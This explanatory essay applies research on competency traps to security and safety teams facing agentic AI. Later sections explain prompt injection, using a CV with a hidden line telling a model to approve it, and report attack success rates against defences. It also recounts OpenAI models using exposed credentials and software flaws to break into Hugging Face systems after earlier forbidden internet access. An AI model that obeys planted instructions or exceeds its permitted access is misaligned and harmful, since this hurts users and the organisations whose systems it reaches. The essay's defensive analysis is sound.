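# Competency traps in security and safety teams facing agentic AI systems

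## What is a competency trap?

A competency trap, a term from the study of organisations, occurs when an organisation gets good results from a familiar procedure, so it keeps practising that procedure and never gets enough practice with a better one to make switching worthwhile. Even capable, hard-working security and safety teams can fall into this trap. They built their skills on ordinary software and on models that only answer questions, but they now have to deal with AI agents that act on their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents can also work around technical controls.

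### Routines and learning by doing

The definition goes back to *Organizational Learning*, a research review by Levitt and March (1988). *Organizational Learning* starts from the observation that organisations act mostly through routines, which can be rules, procedures, tools or shared beliefs about how things work. People match a routine to the situation more often than they work out the consequences afresh. Routines also outlast the people who follow them, so a new analyst inherits the checklist without having lived through the incident that led to it. Organisations judge results against a target, so they distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either.

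Routines get better with use. Studies of aircraft production in the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the factory built more of them, roughly according to

C_n = C_1 n^(-a)

Here C_1 is the direct labour cost of the first airframe, C_n is that of the nth, and a is a constant that sets the speed of learning. Each doubling of the number of airframes built multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(-a). With an illustrative value of a = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about a fifth, so the second airframe costs 80% of the first, the fourth 64% and the eighth 51%. Most of the saving comes early, and costs are highest for those who are new to a routine.

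Levitt and March report that the curve fits production costs reasonably well for many products, firms and countries, though the speed of learning varies a great deal. In most of the studies they reviewed, accumulated output explained more of the improvement than the scale of production, new technology or the experience of individual workers did. This evidence comes from manufacturing, where costs are easy to count. A security team has no comparable count of the attacks it prevented, so it can use the formula as a reason to expect improvement with practice but can't use it to measure that improvement.

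Levitt and March argue that an organisation learns which routine to use while also getting better at the routines it uses, so the routines change while it is still choosing among them. Simpler accounts of learning treat the routines as fixed and the organisation as gradually finding out which is best. In Levitt and March's example, a firm compares office software it has used for years with software it installed last week. The results reflect both the quality of each product and the firm's practice with it, and they do not separate the two.

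Specialising in the routine an organisation practises most usually does no harm, and it is sensible if that routine also has the most potential. Levitt and March define a competency trap as a situation in which good results from an inferior procedure lead an organisation to keep practising it, leaving the organisation with too little experience of a superior procedure to benefit from using it. This definition is narrower than everyday use of the term. An organisation that keeps an old procedure because it cannot afford a new one, or because a manager's standing depends on the old one, may be making a serious mistake, but it is in a competency trap only if its own good results with the old procedure keep it from practising the better one.

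### A worked example

Take an invented team that reviews software for problems. Its old routine pays 9 each time, which could stand for nine real problems found per review. A new routine could eventually pay 15, but the team starts out bad at it. After n earlier uses the new routine pays

15(1 − 0.6 × 0.9^n)

The first use, with n = 0, yields 15 × 0.4 = 6. Each use then closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the yield and 15.

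| Use of the new routine | It pays | Running total compared with the old routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | −3.0 |
| 2nd | 6.9 | −5.1 |
| 3rd | 7.7 | −6.4 |
| 4th | 8.4 | −7.0 |
| 5th | 9.1 | −6.9 |
| 6th | 9.7 | −6.2 |
| 7th | 10.2 | −5.0 |
| 8th | 10.7 | −3.3 |
| 9th | 11.1 | −1.1 |
| 10th | 11.5 | +1.4 |

A team that judges the new routine on any one of its first four uses goes back to the old one, and every figure it relies on is correct. Had it carried on, the fifth use would have beaten the old routine and the tenth would have recovered all the losses. By the twentieth the team would have been about 41 ahead. (Levitt and March treat misreading which action led to which outcome as a separate problem, superstitious learning; this team misreads nothing.)

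They name two conditions that make the trap more or less likely, and changing the numbers shows how each works. One is the size of the gap between what the old and new routines could achieve. If the new routine could yield 25, its first use would yield 10, and no team would go back. If it could yield only 11, it would not beat the old routine until the thirteenth use and would not make up its earlier shortfall until the thirty-second. So the trap is strongest when the new routine is moderately better, because a very large improvement tends to show at once.

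The other condition is the speed of learning. Fast learning within the new routine helps a team avoid the trap. If each use closed three tenths of the remaining distance instead of one tenth, the third use would beat the old routine and the fourth would make up for the earlier losses. Fast learning *among* routines makes the trap more likely, because a team that settles its preference after one or two tries is judging the new routine by its worst results.

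The example understates the problem by keeping the old routine at 9. In practice, a team that returns to the old routine keeps getting better at it. If it reaches 10 by the time somebody proposes the new routine again, the first six uses of the new routine will look like failures, instead of the first four. Levitt and March think that whole industries can settle into inferior methods this way, starting from small and almost accidental early differences, and they give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as familiar cases.

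### Exploring and exploiting

Three years later, March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) described the problem more generally. Exploitation is refining and using what an organisation already knows. Exploration is searching and experimenting, including trying things that may fail. The two compete for the same people and money. March argues that exploration is at a disadvantage because its returns are less certain, arrive later and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that explored. Exploitation gives quick, clear feedback, so an organisation that learns from feedback will get better at exploiting faster than it gets better at exploring. Each gain in skill then raises the reward for using that skill again.

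March also built a simulation of how an organisation's official beliefs and its members' beliefs shape each other. Fifty members hold beliefs, many of them wrong, about 30 features of reality, each set to 1 or −1. The organisation has an initially empty "code" of accepted beliefs. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code changes to reflect the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Over 80 runs per setting, the organisation ended up with the most accurate beliefs when the code changed quickly and members adopted it slowly, because the code can improve only by drawing on members who still disagree with it. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Nobody in the model checks beliefs directly against reality, so the results apply less well to a team that can run tests. Still, the model identifies how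 training newcomers quickly in the accepted way of working can limit what the organisation learns, a harm that doesn't show up in any newcomer's own performance.

*The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) also calls the competency trap the success trap, in which exploitation drives out exploration, and contrasts it with the failure trap. An organisation in the failure trap tries something new, does badly, and switches to something else, never staying with anything long enough to get good at it. The team in the worked example would fall into this trap if it switched to another new routine after each disappointing first use. It would earn 6 every time, less than if it had never tried anything new. Telling a team to experiment more is therefore incomplete advice, because the team also needs to continue some experiments after they start to look bad, and it can't do that with all of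 them.

Levinthal and March describe two levels of learning and observe that learning on one substitutes for learning on the other. When competent staff adjust cleverly within an existing policy, they reduce the pressure to change it. Levinthal and March give the example of a defence manufacturer that responds to a shrinking home budget by selling the same weapons abroad. This is sensible, but it keeps senior management from seeing that the firm's line of business is in trouble. Similarly, an analyst who patches each odd case by hand may keep managers from seeing that a security procedure no longer fits.

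### Does foresight help?

Organisations that look ahead can also fall into the trap, although Levinthal and March's title suggests that only short-sighted ones do. *Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) models a learner that looks ahead, explores a good deal and follows the best possible strategy for dividing effort between exploring and exploiting. The learner chooses between alternatives with the same expected value, some of which start well and decline with practice while others start badly and improve. It still comes to prefer the ones that start well.

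Denrell and Le Mens attribute the bias to an asymmetry in how learners correct errors. A learner who overrates a procedure keeps using it, sees the results fall and revises the opinion, but one who underrates a procedure stops using it and gets no further results that could change the opinion. Denrell calls the general mechanism the hot stove effect, because avoiding whatever went badly leaves a biased set of experiences.

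In an essay for Warwick Business School, Denrell applies this to Kodak, the usual example of a competency trap. Kodak invented the digital camera in 1975, lost money on every one it sold, kept most of its investment in film and went bankrupt in 2012. But Kodak had studied the question in 1981, after Sony produced an electronic camera, and estimated that it had ten years to prepare, which proved about right. Denrell argues that a technology that starts badly may improve or stay bad, and that nobody can tell at the time which will happen. Historians who know the outcome forget the firms that backed other unprofitable technologies and failed. Denrell even calls this a trap that no firm should try to avoid.

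The worked example shows roughly when that conclusion holds. Suppose some new routines that start at 6 improve as in the table while the rest stay at 6, and early results are so noisy that the team needs five uses to tell them apart. Persisting with a routine that never improves then loses 15. Persisting with one that does improve gains about 41 if the team will use it twenty times, but only 1.4 if it will use it ten times. Persisting is therefore worthwhile over twenty uses if a little more than a quarter of slow starters improve, but over ten uses more than nine in ten would have to. A team that expects its tools and threats to change again within a year may thus be right to stay with what it does well, even if the new routine is better.

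Denrell's advice goes too far, though, for teams whose mistakes harm other people. The models show what is best for a learner who bears the losses from a trial and collects the gains. Levinthal and March had already noted that exploration tends to benefit a whole population of organisations more than the one that explores, because the others can copy what works. When a failed safeguard harms outsiders, a choice that is rational for the team can still be bad overall. But it does follow from Denrell and Le Mens that a team in a competency trap was not necessarily careless or short-sighted.

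### Agents, prompts, weights and permissions

*Sapien* (2026) describes an agent as a large language model paired with tools. Some tools gather information, for example by reading an email, and others take actions, such as making a bank transfer. A control program called the harness gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model picks the next tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the model decides that the task is complete. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes making plans, handling uncertain outcomes along the way and working with little or no human oversight. An agent takes actions itself, whereas a plain chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide whether to act on it.

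The system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before any user writes to it. It sets out the model's role, safety policies, answer format and limits on tool use, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and found that instructions about how to operate far outweighed statements of values or rules about refusing. The collection consists of leaked and reconstructed prompts, so it is not a random sample, but a comparison with prompts that vendors published themselves gave a similar result. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, some publish them, and all can change them at short notice, according to *Prompt Governance* (2026).

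Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without using its developer's servers. Developers guard the weights unless they release the model as open-weight, which lets anyone download them.

A permission determines what an account, program or agent may read, change or trigger. The same model poses quite different risks under different permissions. For example, an agent that may only read mail has no direct way to empty a bank account. The consulting firm BCG made this point when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for views on securing agents, arguing that the security question moves from what a model can generate to what a system has permission to execute, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary in *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

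### How a security team ranks what it protects

Security teams can't guard everything equally well, so they rank their assets, meaning anything of value to the organisation. They usually consider three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see the asset, integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority, and availability means that it is there when people need it. NIST's *FIPS 199*, a mandatory standard for US federal agencies, requires them to rate the harm from losing each property as low, moderate or high. The three ratings can differ widely for one asset. For example, a shop's public price list has no confidentiality to lose, but a forged price could cost the shop a lot of money. For AI companies, a critical asset is one whose theft, alteration or loss would do serious harm, so it gets the strongest protection.

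According to a NIST bulletin (2004), agencies use the categories to identify their most important information and systems, and as the starting point for selecting controls. The category therefore influences where a team gains experience. People who spend years keeping a certain kind of file secret become good at keeping files secret. If the danger shifts from theft to alteration, or from a file to an account that an agent uses, changing the category brings new owners, new controls and untuned alarms. The new arrangement is then likely to perform worse for a while than the one it replaces, as with the team whose new routine yields 6.

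Most respondents to NIST wanted to keep the existing frameworks and add sections for agents, though they also described agents as different in kind from both ordinary software and chatbots. These positions are in some tension, but that doesn't amount to a competency trap. Extending a familiar framework preserves years of useful practice, and it becomes a trap only if it leads people to pass over something better.

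### Security teams and safety teams

A security team deals with attackers and the systems they might break into. A safety team examines the model's own behaviour, including harm that nobody intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as its property of withstanding deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

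They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to see whether noise has garbled the message. A checksum doesn't protect against a forger, who can change the message and compute a new checksum. Preventing undetected forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. A team could use checksums successfully for years and learn nothing from them about forgers.

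Security and safety overlap in practice. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it has turned a security failure into a safety failure. A safety flaw can also weaken security, since a model that relies too readily on its input is easier to attack. Institutions sometimes shift from one field towards the other, as the UK did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it towards national security and crime (*The Conscience Fallacy*, 2026). The same paper argues that a security mechanism contributes to safety but does not establish it, because barring a model from a dangerous tool lowers the risk without changing the model's own tendencies.

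Agents make it hard to divide work between security and safety teams by intent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To a security team this looks like an intrusion, but no human attacker was behind it. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend, as a failure of security. The incident was therefore relevant to both kinds of team. According to OpenAI, one internal team had seen an agent taking part in message-board activity, and instances of forbidden internet access, in late May. It said the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to a security incident on July 5 did not know the message board existed.

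## When does experience mislead an organisation?

Studies of real companies give evidence that experience can harm an organisation, and some idea of when. They support parts of the theory of competency traps, but none follows an organisation through the whole process, in which good results with an old procedure keep it from getting enough practice with a better one.

### Banks and their rivals

A 1996 study by William Barnett and Morten Hansen examined competition among banks in Illinois. They expected competition to make banks learn, because a bank under pressure looks for improvements, and each one it finds pushes its rivals to improve too. Evolutionary theorists call this the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Barnett and Hansen found that competition a bank had faced recently lowered its risk of failing, but competition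 it had faced in the distant past raised it. Having faced many different generations of rivals also did harm. They interpreted the harm from old experience as a competency trap.

However, this evidence for a competency trap is indirect. Failure records show when a bank closed but little about how it operated, so nobody observed a bank passing over a better procedure. A bank with a long competitive past may also have old branches or customers in a shrinking town, and either could have contributed to its failure. The result fits the theory but does not rule out these other explanations.

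### What bankers believed about their mergers

*Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) uses a survey of bank mergers to examine more directly what managers thought they had learned. Levitt and March define superstitious learning as learning that feels convincing although people have misread which actions led to which outcomes. Zollo adds that managers often can't even tell whether a past merger went well, so they treat the number of mergers they have done as a measure of their skill. When confidence grows faster than competence, Zollo calls it a confidence trap. Zollo contrasts this with Intel, where managers are unsure what makes their chip factories work so well, so they copy each one down to the colour of the walls.

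Zollo surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies in 1996 and asked them to rate their past mergers from "many problems" to "great". The final sample has 29 banks and 167 mergers. For each merger, Zollo compared the buyer's stock returns over the next 36 months with those of companies of similar size and valuation. The bankers' ratings had almost no relation to these returns (a correlation of 0.06).

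The larger the share of its earlier mergers a bank considered successful, the worse its next one did. A bank one standard deviation more satisfied than average had returns about 21 percentage points lower over the three years, after Zollo allowed for differences in size, experience and the quality of the bank it bought. In Zollo's fullest model, the effect of that extra satisfaction is

−0.14 − 0.18E + 0.19W + 0.14V

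E is the number of earlier mergers, W is the number of written tools, such as checklists and manuals, that the bank had for handling mergers, and V is how much the earlier targets had differed in quality. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average. One standard deviation of E is about ten mergers.

| Type of bank | Effect of extra satisfaction on three-year returns |
|---|---|
| Average in all three | −14 points |
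| More experienced | −32 points |
| More experienced, with more written tools | −13 points |
| More experienced, with more written tools and more varied experience | +1 point |

("More" means one standard deviation above average.) Zollo concludes that enough written knowledge removes the problem entirely. This is true for a bank with average experience, where the effect becomes +5 points, but for a very experienced bank it removes only a little more than half of the loss.

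Varied experience helped the banks in Zollo's study but hurt those in Barnett and Hansen's, perhaps because the two studies measure different things. Zollo's banks repeated one task on targets of different quality, so they could compare cases, whereas a bank that has faced many generations of rivals may have adapted to conditions that no longer exist. Varied experience probably helps most when a team can compare the cases directly.

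Zollo inferred confidence from the pattern of ratings and returns and never measured it directly. The ratings came from one manager per bank, looking back as far as ten years. A bank's stock also reflects everything else the bank does, including other mergers in the same three years. Banks that write manuals may simply be better run. The survey is good evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to skill in mergers, but it does not establish that writing manuals would solve the problem elsewhere.

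### Does practice produce skill?

The theory of the competency trap assumes that practice makes an organisation better. Anand, Mulotte and Ren (2016), in *Does experience imply learning?*, tested this on 437 aircraft projects, which firms had developed alone or with partners, or built under licence. Firms with more experience of a method did better with it. But firms tend to choose methods they are already good at, so experience can reflect existing skill as well as build it. Once Anand and colleagues allowed for this, the benefit of experience was no longer statistically significant.

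In the Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know*, Charlotte Ren presents the study as further evidence for the competency trap, arguing that firms that repeat what they do well may overlook something better. The data don't establish a trap, because the study did not identify better opportunities that firms had missed, and a firm that sticks to what it is good at may be choosing correctly. The finding also weakens one step in the theory, because if practice adds little skill, an unfamiliar method that starts badly may stay bad, and a firm that drops it would lose nothing.

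Ren distinguishes operational work, such as building ships or making chips, from rare, complicated decisions, such as how to enter a market. People learn less from repetition in the second kind, which limits how far this result applies. Security teams do both. An analyst who handles hundreds of similar alerts may well get better at handling them, but a manager who decides once every few years which assets deserve the strongest protection gets very little practice.

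The most direct attempt to distinguish a competency trap from superstitious learning also comes from the aircraft industry. In *Does pre-entry licensing undermine the performance of subsequent independent activities?*, Mulotte, Dussauge and Mitchell (2013) studied 113 cases in which a firm launched its first independently developed aircraft of a given type between 1944 and 2000. Firms that had previously built another company's design under licence sold about 240 units of their own first design, against an estimated 870 if they had started on their own or with a partner. The shortfall was larger when the new aircraft was much more complex than the licensed one.

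Mulotte and colleagues blame superstitious learning. A licensee manufactures and sells an aircraft that the licensor designed, so it sees only part of what made the product succeed and easily credits itself with too much. They also considered a competency trap, meaning that the licensees' skills had gone out of date. They reasoned that such a trap should also hurt firms that had designed their own aircraft from the start, but found no significant difference between those firms' first and later designs.

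This check doesn't rule out a trap as Levitt and March define it. A firm can sell steadily for decades with an inferior procedure and never learn from its sales what a better one would have brought in. The main result also depends on only 16 cases of licensing first, and it leaves out firms that licensed and never produced a design of their own. Still, the explanation fits Mulotte (2014), who studied 278 aircraft introductions by 94 firms and found that experience had the most potential to improve results in internal development and rather little in licensing. A security team that runs a vendor's detection product is in a similar position to a licensee, since it sees the alerts but not the choices that produced them.

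### When familiar parts fit together differently

Experience can also mislead a firm that understands every component of a new product. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described this in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), a study of companies that made photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected data on the industry's development projects from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed people who had worked on them.

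The technology passed through five generations in that time, and each had a different market leader. Canon's share of sales fell from 67% in one generation to 21% in the next. Perkin-Elmer's fell from 78% to 10%, and GCA's from 55% to 12%. The components changed fairly little from one generation to the next, but the connections between them changed a great deal.

Kasper Instruments was one of the firms that lost out. Its early machines pressed a patterned mask against the wafer. Its later proximity aligner held the mask a tiny distance away, so the mechanism that set the gap mattered much more. Kasper treated the aligner as a modified version of the old machine, and it did not set the gap accurately enough. When customers complained, Kasper's engineers blamed the customers' handling of the wafers, which had usually been the cause with the old machines. The engineers then examined Canon's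 better proximity aligner and concluded that it was a copy of their own.

Henderson and Clark argue that experience can mislead a firm because of how it divides up work. Engineers form groups around components and learn which other groups they need to talk to and which information they can ignore. These habits save time as long as the components keep affecting each other in the same ways. When those interactions change, the habits remain, and nobody is responsible for noticing the change. An agent poses the same difficulty for a security team that knows language models, browsers and user accounts well but has assigned each to a different group.

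The study covers one small industry with a handful of leaders, and the people interviewed already knew who had won. It is also an imperfect example of a competency trap. The established firms did get some practice by building the new generation of machines, but they struggled because they misunderstood what they were practising.

### Why a quiet year teaches so little

A year without a known intrusion may mean that a security team's defence worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder got in unnoticed. Safety teams have a similar problem, since a model that passes its tests may be safe or may be dangerous only in situations that the tests left out.

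A year without an intrusion is weak evidence that a defence is good, as an invented example shows. Suppose a serious attack comes in one year out of five, and a good defence stops 90% of such attacks while a poor one stops 50%. The chance of a year without an intrusion is then 98% with the good defence and 90% with the poor one. A manager who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be 52% confident of having the good one after one such year, and only 60% confident after five. This assumes that the team notices every intrusion. If the team detects 90% of the intrusions that get past the good defence but only half of those that get past the poor one, the manager should be only 54% confident after five years with no detected intrusions.

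Levitt and March point out that in very good times only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure. An organisation therefore comes to associate whatever it is doing with success, and settles on routines that it chose early and somewhat arbitrarily. They add that promotion for good results makes senior managers overestimate how far they can control risks. A security chief who has risen through ten years with few incidents may sincerely believe that the team's procedures are the reason.

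Organisations also judge success against targets, and Levitt and March describe how those targets change. A team can change what it counts, for example by redefining an "incident", or change the level it aims for. A team that always aims to match last year's figure will succeed or fail largely by chance, while one that keeps a low target for many years will succeed almost whatever it does. Even failure may not discredit a policy, because its supporters tend to conclude that the organisation should have pursued it more vigorously.

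### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. In principle, people can learn from it because it exposes a weakness without the damage. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether they do. They asked students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, had failed or had escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and differently from the one who failed.

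In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure less probable. This weakens the defence that survival is some evidence of safety, so they were right to lower their estimate of the danger. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, a security team could keep an accurate figure in its risk register and still take bigger risks after a near miss.

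How people interpret a near miss affects how they prepare for the next hazard. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes between seeing it as a disaster the system withstood and seeing it as one that almost happened. People who take the first view prepare less, while reminders of the harm that the event almost caused make them prepare more. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, brought this research to security readers. A security team can see a blocked intrusion as the controls holding or as the attacker getting as far as the last of them.

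The evidence that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming is mixed, although AIHA, a professional association for workplace health and safety, calls the research "unequivocal". *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose between safe and disaster-prone villages in a simulated world. Seeing neighbouring houses destroyed made participants slightly more likely to move away, although being hit themselves had a much larger effect. The exact risks were on the screen throughout, which may have made false reassurance less likely. In a study of two hurricanes in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first played only a minor role in people's decisions about the second.

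Managers can influence what their staff learn from near misses. Design World describes a study of problems during unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, which found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Unlike the laboratory studies, this is field evidence, but periods with safety-minded leaders may have differed in other ways. Together, the studies suggest that people usually learn less from near misses than they should, and sometimes learn the wrong lesson.

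### How anomalies become normal

A whole organisation can come to accept harmless anomalies when they keep recurring. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in one of the booster rockets had failed. Rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal the joint against hot gas.

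Engineers first found erosion on a booster O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They investigated, calculated that the seal had a margin of safety and judged the erosion an acceptable risk. When they found more damage after later flights, they analysed it and again judged it acceptable, each time using the damage they had already accepted as the baseline. The evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't prove their case to the standard NASA expected, and their managers overruled them.

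Vaughan studied the archives, interviewed participants, and concluded that people had mostly followed the safety rules. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Each decision looked reasonable next to the previous one, and only somebody who compared the latest damage with the original design would have seen how far the standard had moved.

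Vaughan's history covers a single case, studied after its outcome was known. Engineers rightly accept some anomalies in every complex system, and one case can't show how often such decisions turn out badly. Similar behaviour also occurs outside engineering. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, where residents who had escaped serious damage tended to expect little harm from later threats.

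### A thousand alerts

An invented example combines several of these problems. A company's test systems produce 1,000 security alerts, of which 998 are harmless and two are real intrusions. Engineers routinely do unusual things on test systems, so the analysts close every alert as "test traffic". They miss both intrusions but are still right 99.8% of the time, a higher success rate than most of the company's procedures achieve.

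Let c be the cost of investigating one alert and L the loss from one missed intrusion, and assume that an investigation always finds the truth in time to prevent the loss. Closing everything costs 2L. Investigating everything costs 1,000c. Closing everything is therefore the worse policy when

2L > 1,000c, or L > 500c

If an investigation costs $50, investigating every alert breaks even when an intrusion costs $25,000. This comparison doesn't depend on the team's accuracy. Investigating every alert may be impractical, but the team can investigate a subset. If it can pick out 100 alerts that include both intrusions, investigating only those pays once an intrusion costs more than 50 investigations.

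Now suppose the company starts running agents on its test systems and real intrusions rise from two to ten per 1,000 alerts. Closing every alert is still right 99% of the time. A manager who watches accuracy sees it fall by less than one percentage point, but expected losses have grown fivefold and the break-even point has dropped from 500 investigations to 100.

The team can't discover its mistake from its records, because it logs each missed intrusion as test traffic. By the end of the year the records show 1,000 harmless alerts out of 1,000, which seems to justify closing the next thousand without investigation. Denrell and Le Mens's point about underrated procedures applies here, since the analysts get no results from investigations they don't carry out. Checking a few alerts at random helps only slowly. If the team investigates 50 out of every 1,000, it has about a 10% chance of finding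 at least one of the two intrusions, and after ten batches it still has more than a one-in-three chance of having found none.

Real threats are also harder to spot when they are rare, even for people who are looking for them. In experiments with dashboard-camera videos, viewers missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when 50% did.

Closing alerts becomes a competency trap only if the team concludes from its good record that it need not learn to investigate test systems. Its occasional investigations are then slow and inconclusive, and each poor attempt makes closing alerts look like the better use of an analyst's day. An overworked team may instead close alerts because it has no time for anything else, which is not a competency trap.

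### Conditions that predict trouble

A team is in a competency trap only if its good results are what keeps it from practising a better procedure. Whether or not it is in one, experience is more likely to mislead it under these conditions:

- Serious failures are rare, and nobody rechecks the cases that the team has closed as harmless.
- The team sees only part of the process that produces its results.
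- Familiar components start to affect each other in new ways while separate groups still look after them.
- Harmless anomalies keep recurring, and staff compare each one with the last instead of with the original standard.
- The team has long, uniform experience and has never written down why it thinks its procedure works.

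## Why is prompt injection mistaken for SQL injection?

Prompt injection happens when a model follows instructions that somebody has placed in the material it reads. It looks much like SQL injection, a website flaw that security teams have known about for decades and can reliably fix. Their experience helps them recognise the problem in language models, but it can also lead them to expect an equally reliable fix, which nobody has found.

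### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is the language that programs use to query a database. Suppose a library's website asks for a member's surname and pastes it into a ready-made query:

`SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = 'Lee'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. If the member is called O'Brien, the query becomes

`SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`

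The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name, tries to read "Brien" as part of the command and reports an error. This member meant no harm, but an attacker could carry out an SQL injection by choosing the characters after the apostrophe so that the database runs the attacker's own command.

The cure is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a query with a gap in it,

`SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = ?`

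and sends the surname separately. The database has already settled what the query does, so it can only treat the surname as a name. The website doesn't have to recognise malicious input at all.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups SQL injection with other flaws in which a computer treats data as instructions. Engineers contained one of these, the buffer overflow, partly by marking areas of memory as data that the processor will not run. According to the paper, structural defenses succeeded against both flaws where detection had failed.

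### Hidden text in a CV

A recruiter's system might give a model an instruction to score a CV against the job requirements, followed by the CV. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), imagines a candidate who hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

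A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritise their instructions, and either measure makes an attack less likely to succeed. But the model can still follow instructions in the CV, whereas the database always treats a parameter as a value.

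Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that perfect protection inside such a model is impossible. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same list whoever wrote it. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and somebody has to guess from the model's internal numbers which kind a piece of text is. Even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

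½(1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two kinds of text are inside the model. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, the best possible guess about which kind a text is will still be wrong one time in twenty.

Pant and colleagues show that the numbers representing instructions and CVs overlap when text first enters the model, because the two share words. Deeper in the model, the numbers also depend on the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues only assume that they overlap there. The argument is a good reason to distrust any promise of perfect protection, but a team can't use it to predict how often attacks will succeed.

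Changes to the model can lower that rate. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes models that read different kinds of text through separate streams. Attacks on these models succeeded less often on nearly every benchmark, though the models still struggled on a test that let the attacker keep trying. Defences of this kind are generally weak against repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

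### The fix that web security staff expect

David C reports from conversations that many security professionals with web experience assume prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, though these conversations don't establish how common the mistake is. People who expect a complete fix may look for a product that provides one and then wrongly consider the problem solved. David C thinks organisations can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage, and that a language model may be the wrong tool when they can't accept the remaining risk.

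The post warns particularly against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always reword the instruction. According to the post, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites, and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

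Test results can make a weak defence look like the expected fix. Narisetty and colleagues describe work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve published defences. Most of these had let through almost no attacks in their developers' tests. Attackers who knew how each defence worked then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers' tests measured resistance only to a fixed set of attacks, but people took the results as evidence of resistance to attackers in general.

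### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills with debugging output.

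The compiler acted for both the customer and the company, and it could not keep their authority separate. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging notes was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. A developer who gives a chatbot access to email makes a similar change, because text that could previously only spoil an answer can now cause the chatbot to send a message.

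Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no such reference to give the compiler. David C argues that nobody can fix a language model this way, because it doesn't reliably distinguish between the people whose text it reads. Designers should therefore assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model can use its tools.

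David C takes a rule from an online exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Job applicants can't approve their own applications or read other people's, so a model shouldn't be able to do either while reading a CV.

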